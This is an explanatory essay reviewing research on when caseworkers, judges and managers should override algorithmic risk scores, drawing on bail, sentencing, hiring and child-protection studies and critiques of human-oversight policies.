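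The missing outcomes can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose two men have the same low risk score, but one has just threatened a witness. The judge detains him and releases the other, who behaves well. An analyst who uses the released man's behavior to guess what the detained man would have done will conclude that the judge jailed someone harmless, when she may have prevented an assault.

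The bail result depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which the data can't show. Depending on whether all of them would have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using the court's rota. Judges work in shifts, so defendants are assigned to them almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and the misconduct rate among those released is 12%, while a lenient judge releases 95% and the rate is 13.5%. The misconduct rate then rises by 0.1 points for each extra percentage point of defendants released. Extending that line to 100% gives 14%, an estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those a strict judge would detain. The economists drew such lines for a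 range of score cutoffs to estimate how the tool would have performed at each judge's release rate. A more cautious version extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the extreme possibilities beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would get into trouble if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate but raise the number of incidents. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants got into trouble (0.83 × 15.9), and about 15 would if everyone were released. The comparison shows how poorly the judges chose whom to release, but a city might still have reasons to detain some defendants.

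Hiring has the same problem, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly solved this by following applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work later, though this leaves out anyone who was never hired. Green applicants passed over in favour of a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. For greens passed over in favour of a yellow, the gap was only 4% and could be due to chance.

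### Goals that the tool does not measure

An override can also look like a mistake because the person had a goal other than the outcome the tool predicts. In Virginia, for example, courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for being recommended an alternative to prison with those who scored just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, but those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and got sentences about 23% shorter. So judges did pay attention to the score, but they gave an alternative to fewer than half of the defendants recommended for one.

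The economists then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and the economists found no robust evidence that reoffending did. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

The judges' departures from the scores seem to have been more than mistakes, because they followed a pattern of leniency toward young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. In the economists' simulations, strictly following the scores would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. With judges free to depart from the scores, it rose by 4 points. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac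 describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

This is a serious objection to judging overrides by the tool's own target. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may agree with the tool's prediction. Someone who wants overrides to be rare can reply that mercy for the young should be written into the rule, for instance as a lower recommended sentence for everyone under 23, so that it doesn't depend on which judge a defendant gets. Unwritten goals can also be bad ones. Virginia's judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist risk scores. Writing goals into the rule works less well for goals that are hard to specify, such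 as responding to the particular circumstances of one crime.

The objection has less force in the bail study, because the law gave judges a single goal. To allow for judges who cared more about violence than about missed court dates, the economists weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Mercy for the young doesn't explain most of the gap, since at least 74% of judges did worse in every group the economists examined, whether they grouped defendants by age, race, education or seriousness of the charge. The less accurate judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

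### Human-AI combinations and newer models

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to answer the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the AI helped where people were better than the AI, but adding a person hurt where the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights a task of spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

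Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them done before capable language models were in wide use, so the averages don't measure how people work with the models of late 2026. The pattern may well still hold, though, since overrides that help with a weak tool can do harm with a better one. In the bail study, for example, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose slightly, from 90% to 95%, when they were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm than the one the city used.

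Newer evidence is kinder to people, but it comes from a different arrangement. Researchers gathered over 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and language models, for more than 2,100 written medical cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because the two make different mistakes. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If three diagnosticians are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, at least two are wrong together in:

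3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

A majority vote therefore halves the errors. If all three tend to fail on the same patients, most of the gain disappears.

In those groups, each doctor and each model answered independently and the researchers combined the answers, so nobody overrode anybody. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may repeat its mistakes, and one who makes the final decision can reject a correct answer. The result therefore gives more support to collecting staff's own judgement before they see the output, and counting it, than to letting them reverse the output afterwards. The models were also from the GPT-4 generation, far behind today's, and the cases were written descriptions. The hiring, bail and sentencing studies did not involve language models.

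### Checks, feedback and an earned right to override

Most people who hold this view would keep overrides but make weakly justified ones harder, and the mildest way to do that is to require a written reason. A colleague can check a reason like "this record belongs to another man" within minutes, but not one like "seemed untrustworthy." Written reasons would also help distinguish mistakes about risk from acts of mercy, a distinction the Virginia researchers had to infer from sentencing patterns.

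Requiring a supervisor's approval is a stronger check. In the bail city, the officers who prepared reports for judges could recommend an override only if a supervisor agreed. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain the defendant. The supervisors did not correct this tendency toward harshness, perhaps because they faced the same risk of blame. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

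Hoffman and colleagues raise the possibility of capping the number of exceptions a manager may make. Outside pressure alone seems less promising. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing re-election. Just before a competitive election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

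All of these checks apply to everyone equally, but the bail study found that a minority of judges improved on the tool. The economists split the judges into two groups by skill. Compared with the tool, the more skilled group lowered misconduct by about 1.5 percentage points, and the less skilled group raised it by about 3.5. Both groups overrode the tool equally often and for defendants who looked much the same on the tool's measures, so a cap on overrides would have restrained the more skilled judges as much as the less skilled ones.

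The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the tool lacked. The less skilled judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to news. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely moved. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race, when deciding whether to set cash bail.

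Some of this may be teachable, and Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback on which released defendants got into trouble. But selective labels are a problem here too. A judge would learn which of her releases went badly but not which of her detentions were needless, so the feedback could make a harsh judge harsher. She would need to compare her results with those of colleagues who released more people with the same scores.

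The most ambitious proposal is to let only those who beat the tool override it. Skill does persist. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Identifying the skilled judges is much harder. An average judge in the study handled about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 510 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives her rate a margin of error of about three points either way:

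1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 510) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

That is more than the average gap between the judges and the tool. Angelova and colleagues warn that most estimates for single judges are too imprecise to rely on. Their "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the tool is below 90%. This standard works for comparing groups but would be a poor basis for a licence. Seniority would not work either, because years of experience did not predict skill. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

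An organization can also learn from its best staff without knowing exactly who they are. Angelova and colleagues propose adding to the tool the information that skilled judges use. If details of a defendant's mental health or drug use improve the predictions, every defendant benefits, including those who come before a less skilled judge. But some facts, like a broken leg, are too rare to appear in the data, so even a much better tool would need someone with the power to make an exception.

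## The view that the organization, not the individual, must catch errors

People who hold the first two views disagree about how freely a caseworker or judge may depart from an AI output, but they all expect that person to catch at least some errors. People who hold the third view think an organization should not count on this. They add that a right to override can do harm, because a bad system looks supervised once somebody has permission to correct it.

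### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on how people should oversee government software. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes on its own, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having a clerk click "approve" on each output. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input but don't define it precisely.

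Those seven suggest that an overseer should be free to disagree, understand the system and weigh all relevant information. Green doubts that this reliably improves decisions. People who are free to disagree tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase their trust in an output even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Green cites an exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. All this research dates from 2021 or earlier, so it is a weak guide to how people handle today's systems. But Green's main demand is that an agency that relies on its staff to catch errors should first show that they can.

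If they can't, a rule requiring oversight gives politicians and the public a false sense of security. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with the score and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score that may not change any sentences can't improve sentencing. The argument is slightly too simple, since a score could change some sentences without being the only reason for any of them. But the court had little evidence that judges could use a doubtful score in this limited way.

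European and British guidance warns that if people agree with a system too often, regulators should treat its decisions as fully automated. Green replies that an agency should repair or abandon a tool that needs frequent overrides. Clerks who regularly override an accurate tool will mostly replace correct outputs with wrong ones. If a tool is wrong 40% of the time, the agency can't solve that problem by having clerks override it more often.

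Green also argues that these policies move blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. With a failure rate that high, a careful detective would have treated any match as a weak lead, so the detective bears a substantial share of the blame, but disciplining him won't stop the system from giving other detectives bad matches.

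### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this transfer of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something they only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

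Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were closed. The operators also couldn't read the level of cooling water directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the core melted.

Switching off the pumps was a disastrous override. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and design, but concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The plant's managers got less attention, though they had known about trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

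Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. The evidence for the wider pattern is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often operators take the blame. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer instead. Those accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized events. By that reasoning, the press is less likely to blame a caseworker who lets a wrong benefit decision through than a reactor operator, though managers may be just as likely to blame either.

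### What an effective overseer needs

The operators at Three Mile Island could stop the pumps but did not know what would happen when they did. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

Sterz and colleagues argue that these two conditions, together with self-control, are also what makes a person morally responsible. With their fourth condition, fitting intentions, that gives a formula:

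Effectiveness = Moral responsibility + Fitting intentions

So an organization that withholds information from its overseers loses the safeguard they provide and most of its moral grounds for blaming them. Several people can be responsible at once, and a manager who knew of a danger and could have removed it is still responsible even if an operator could have removed it too. The formula covers only moral responsibility, and legal liability may differ.

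Overseers seem to feel less responsible when they have less control. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. If that feeling makes people less watchful, overseers who lack the power to act may also notice fewer errors.

The conditions also point to a drawback of requiring written reasons for overrides, as people who want overrides to be rare recommend. Having to explain herself can make an overseer more attentive. But if she must file a report after every override, she may let a wrong output stand because she cannot put her doubt into words. An organization could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a random sample of the outputs that staff accept, so that accepting an output would not always avoid the paperwork.

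Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough in a given job. Anyone who wants to certify that an overseer meets the four conditions has to choose that threshold.

### The assumptions that the EDPS rejects

The briefing cited earlier about content moderators and Basque police comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines twelve assumptions organizations make when they put a person in charge of software.

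Perhaps the most damaging assumption is that operators have the authority to decide. The EDPS gives the example of an algorithm that Ofqual, an exam regulator in the UK, used to adjust grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements. The example is a problem for the third view because it shows that a check by an institution can be as ineffective as one by an individual. The people without power were experts who looked at the whole system, not clerks who looked at single cases.

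Another assumption is that operators have the means to override. In the Polish job centres, counsellors could change a profile on the screen, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to override, and a better interface would not have solved any of these problems.

Organizations also tend to assume that software will pass unusual cases to a person. When a claimant's income records conflict, a benefits system can do this only if someone has built it to detect the conflict and stop. Explanations of the software's recommendations are also less helpful than they seem. In an experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for invented patients, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

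The EDPS also doubts that overseers will always have the right intentions. It cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This strongly supports the third view, because it suggests that overseers will share an employer's bad priorities.

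When an operator misses an alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage. A follow-up EDPS checklist (2026) adds that oversight should match the risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where a decision could seriously harm someone's rights.

### Approval before use

Green would instead require an agency to justify a tool in a written report before using it for important decisions. Some uses, including police face recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the software is. For other uses, whether the agency may use the tool would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. To count as trustworthy, a tool must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data.

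| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People mostly or wholly decide; the tool helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy tool | The tool mostly or wholly decides | People mostly or wholly decide; the tool helps only where research shows a benefit |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make results worse when a trustworthy tool handles routine decisions. Green largely agrees with people who want overrides to be rare for such decisions.

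If the agency plans to combine people and software, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use the tool. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by checking whether staff override it differently for people of different races. The agency's report goes to the public or an elected body, which can refuse approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get city council approval before using surveillance technology.

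Testing overseers takes more work than it may seem. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and an agency wants to know what share of the errors its staff catch, give or take 10 percentage points. If the share is near one half, it needs about 96 wrong outputs:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 96) ≈ 0.10

Staff would have to review about 4,800 cases to come across 96 errors naturally, and someone would have to know the right answer in each. Planting errors takes less work. The EDPS describes how airport scanners show fictional weapons on X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she missed one. A benefits agency could add invented files to the queue in the same way. This would also test staff under their normal workload, which a laboratory cannot do, though invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

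### The objection that review is slow and misses the single case

An institution that tests a tool in advance and samples its outputs afterwards will still miss most individual errors. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a month, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers check a random 2%. They will find about two of the errors, and only after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS acknowledges this weakness and suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. That would not help with Meehl's broken leg, which is too rare for advance tests to include and may not lower the software's confidence.

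Delay has a price as well. If staff get 15% of cases wrong and a new tool would get 10% wrong, a six-month review in an office with 1,000 cases a month costs:

6 × 1,000 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 300 avoidable errors

Green does not estimate how long reviews would take, but a review that kept Michigan's fraud software out of use would have justified a long delay. Approval by elected politicians is not enough, since Australian ministers approved Robodebt. Requiring the department to publish its own evidence against income averaging might have made more difference.

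The usual reply is that organizations can combine the two kinds of check. Green does not want to remove people from decisions, and the EDPS wants institutional review to complement human oversight. If a tool makes the same mistake in thousands of files, changing the tool corrects them all faster and more consistently than separate overrides could. But the officer who has a file open may be the only person able to notice in time that it contains someone else's criminal record. If she records why she overrode the output, reviewers can look for the same fault elsewhere.

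This seems right, provided that the agency does not approve a weak tool because staff can override it. The agency should rely on staff to catch only the errors they caught in tests. The combination also does not answer one of Green's objections. If a tool is unjust even when it is accurate, better oversight will make it harder to get rid of.

### The facts on which the three views part

Supporters of a protected right expect frontline overrides to do more good than harm once staff have practical authority. People who want overrides to be rare expect that most staff still won't achieve this, especially as tools improve. The third view also depends on whether organizations correct the errors they discover. The managers of Robodebt had ample evidence of their error but continued the scheme.

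## Whether caseworkers can tell when a score is wrong

Child protection hotlines provide the most direct evidence on whether frontline staff can recognize a wrong output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave hotline workers wrong risk scores for well over a year, and researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

Teachers, doctors, police officers and neighbours call the hotline when they suspect someone is mistreating a child. State law requires an investigation of every allegation of abuse, but the county decides whether to investigate neglect and other less severe concerns. A needless visit can frighten and stigmatize a family, but a child may remain in danger if the county doesn't investigate when it should.

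### The Allegheny tool and its defaults

Since August 2016 the county's staff have made these decisions with the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that gives each referral (a report about one or more children) a score from 1 to 20. For each child, the original version predicted the chance of another report within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if it did. The screen showed the highest score for any child in the referral. The county later dropped the prediction of repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The score now reflects only the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

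The model uses official records, such as earlier reports, court cases and use of mental health services. Workers review the same records, along with the new report, before running the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

The software also fills in a default decision for some referrals. As of April 2024, it defaulted to an investigation if the score was 18 to 20 and at least one child was under 16, and to no investigation if the score was 1 to 12 and every child was at least seven. Supervisors may undo either default. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to drop a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one, so adding an investigation is easier than removing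 one.

The high-risk default is the older of the two, and the county originally called it "mandatory". *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which covers roughly the tool's first two years, found that supervisors still declined to investigate 21% of the children under this default. Supervisors had to document a reason for each override, yet their override rate was much higher than that of the Polish job centres or the Spanish police.

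### A fault that produced wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed the scores blindly. Database queries had returned zeros for facts that were on file, which made some scores wrong, more often too low than too high. The researchers recalculated each score from the correct data and compared it with the one the worker saw. Most of the displayed scores were identical or close to the corrected ones, but some were on the wrong side of the threshold for the mandatory default.

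Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the screen, the two shares would have been about the same. They investigated 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory flag, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among referrals that should have had the flag, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

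The later investigations provide a partial check on these choices. In the 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the scores, so they were not just agreeing with the software.

Staff seem to have been better at noticing risk that the score missed than at dismissing risk that it exaggerated. More than half of the mistaken flags still led to an investigation, and scores that were too high made little visible difference outside the top band. This may be partly because flagged referrals were investigated by default, and dropping one required a supervisor's approval. In interviews summarized by the county's department, some workers also described pressure to follow the tool and a reluctance to do the extra work of disagreeing.

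In this study, a score was "wrong" if the software had miscalculated it. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, since a child with a score of 19 may be safe, and the study cannot show whether workers notice bad predictions of this kind. The fault was unusually easy to work around because the correct records were available in another system and many of the workers had screened calls without a score before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts contributed to the result. A caseworker who sees only the faulty data would be much less likely to notice a problem.

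*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the workers did not know the software was faulty. They overrode many wrong scores because the scores did not fit the family they were assessing. The county might have found the fault sooner if it had regularly compared overrides with the underlying records.

Cheng and Chouldechova also tested whether experience helped. They called workers senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards, and junior if they started later and handled at least 300. Senior workers recommended more investigations, even for referrals with the same score and similar facts, and their decisions followed the scores less closely. But the researchers found no evidence that senior workers were better at compensating for the fault. This fits the bail study, where years of experience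 did not predict skill. The result is mildly reassuring for agencies that worry about losing staff who learned the job without a score. However, the junior workers in this study still had senior colleagues nearby, and an office without any might do worse.

### Two findings about race

Staff may also go against a score because they think the data behind it are unfair. Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more and no others.

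| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap more than twice as large as the one workers produced with its help. The researchers observed and interviewed 13 staff members to find out why. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, which is more common among Black families, so they discounted those scores. Some deliberately adjusted for biased reporting, while others said race played no part in their decisions. The smaller gap does not by itself prove that workers corrected errors, because the two groups of children may have needed different amounts of help.

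The workers were less accurate than the tool when judged by the outcomes it was designed to predict. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, and workers with the tool were right 46.5%. But the researchers suggest that this comparison may judge workers on a task they were not trying to do. The workers said they were not trying to predict new reports or foster care. Divorcing parents sometimes report each other out of spite, and a teenager can enter foster care after a family conflict without any abuse. Workers instead looked for immediate danger, such as a home with no food.

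Results differ under other definitions of accuracy. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, which the county commissioned, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if no new report arrived within two months. Cheng and colleagues report that, by this standard, accuracy rose for investigated children after the tool was introduced and may have fallen slightly for children who were not investigated.

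Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about race, that the tool itself reduced disparities. They studied how the racial gap changed after the tool was introduced, using more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020. Among referrals with the same score, the gap in investigation rates shrank by 2.7 points from 5.9 percentage points. For the highest scores it shrank by 8.8 points, or 83%, apparently because staff began to investigate more high-risk white children. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had helped build the tool.

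The findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who had no tool. Workers using the tool may have produced a smaller gap than either the tool or workers would have produced alone. The gap narrowed most among the highest scores, where most referrals came with a default that workers needed a supervisor's approval to override. That gives some support to the case for checking overrides.

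### What caseworkers say when they disagree with a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discussed and decided what to do about 207 referrals. For a randomly selected portion of the referrals, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral and looked at the score only after reading the family's history and the new report and discussing what to do.

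The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team's view. Caseworkers also tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." This was partly reasonable, since the predicted risk differed only moderately across those scores. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care, and a child with a 20 had a 35% chance.

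Extreme scores got more attention, but when one conflicted with the team's view, the team usually found a reason to discount it. One team dropped a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another thought a score was too high because it counted allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. These reasons were sensible, but others were guesses about software the caseworkers did not understand well. For example, some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though the model did not use criminal records.

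A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a score of 16 prompted a team to reconsider cuts that might have come from abuse or from scratching. In the other, a team had planned to drop an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. Across all the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

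The transcripts come from the months after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, so their habits may have been different later. Still, the teams looked for faults in a score only when it differed from their own judgment. This is a weakness in this kind of oversight, because nobody has a reason to check a wrong score that matches a wrong first impression.

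The recordings were part of a year-long randomized trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with access to the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger. These teams also spent about 5% less time on each referral, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The trial could not establish whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, attribute this to pandemic disruption and the way the trial assigned referrals.

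### What the workers knew that the tool did not

The Douglas County model used 460 facts about each family, but none came from the new report. An Allegheny worker complained that the score there also left out the new report, so it would be no higher if the report described a father killing the mother in front of the children. Staff could also judge whether the caller was trustworthy and whether the family was already getting help.

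Some of what caseworkers knew had little to do with risk. Cheng and colleagues watched an Allegheny caseworker handle a referral with a score of 20, the highest possible. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. That override made sense even if the score summarized the family's history well.

Hotlines are therefore a likely place to find good overrides, because every referral comes with new facts that the score omits, whereas Meehl's broken leg was a rarity. As the bail study showed, though, extra facts don't guarantee good judgement. Caseworkers' advantage over the score may also shrink. Eiermann and colleagues point out that newer AI tools can analyse written descriptions of the allegations, which these models did not use.

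The best evidence that workers can use their extra knowledge comes from a second randomized trial, in Larimer County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills randomly chose the families for which teams of about five could consult a score. The trial had 4,681 observations. Consulting the score was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county did not investigate more families. Hospital records are a better test than foster care or repeat reports, because they don't depend on what the child protection agency decides to do next.

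The teams got this result by shifting investigations toward children who were more likely to come to harm, but children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to pay more attention to family structure and recent changes in the home. The gains were largest in complex referrals, including those where the team had said it was unsure. Perhaps the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's past, which left them more time to consider its current situation.

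In simulations, people with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone. This finding is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical obstacles kept Grimon and Mills from testing a group in which the tool alone determined the decisions.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report less encouraging results from a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, teams there could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used this difference to study about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. They report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, did not affect investigations of high-risk ones, and had less effect as time passed. Use of the tool seems to have grown over the same period, so teams may have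 been looking at the score without letting it change their decisions much.

The design is weak, however. Morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, and the referrals themselves differed somewhat. The researchers could not separate the effect of the score from these differences, because unreliable timestamps kept them from comparing the two sessions before the tool was introduced. Vaithianathan also helped to develop several of these tools. The fading effect is still worth taking seriously, because a trial that lasts about a year could miss it.

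### Ignoring a score and correcting it

The fault in Allegheny County shows that workers did not obey the scores blindly, but it can't show that they used them. A worker who never looked at the scores would also have been more likely to investigate families whose displayed score was too low, because those families tend to seem at greater risk than others with the same displayed score.

Other evidence suggests they did. After the tool arrived, the share of referrals that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% where the correct score met the mandatory threshold, and fell where the score was low or moderate. Yet staff were just as likely to investigate high-risk referrals that had lost their flag because of the fault, which would be surprising if the flag had caused the rise. The tool may have made staff take family history more seriously in every case, or something else in the office may have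 changed in 2016.

The table uses invented numbers to show the difference between ignoring a score and correcting it. It gives the share of right decisions made by three kinds of worker.

| Worker | Correct score shown | No score shown | Wrong score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the score | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Corrects the score | 80% | 70% | 70% |

A worker who corrects scores does better with a correct score than with none, and no worse with a wrong one. To identify such a worker, a researcher needs results for correct scores, wrong scores and no score, and none of these studies has all three. The fault in Allegheny County allowed a comparison of correct and wrong scores, but every referral had a score. The Larimer County trial compared a working score with no score, and workers who ignored the score could not have produced the fall in injuries.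 Together the two results suggest that some caseworkers do correct scores, although they come from different counties with different tools. The Douglas County transcripts look much more like workers ignoring scores than correcting them.

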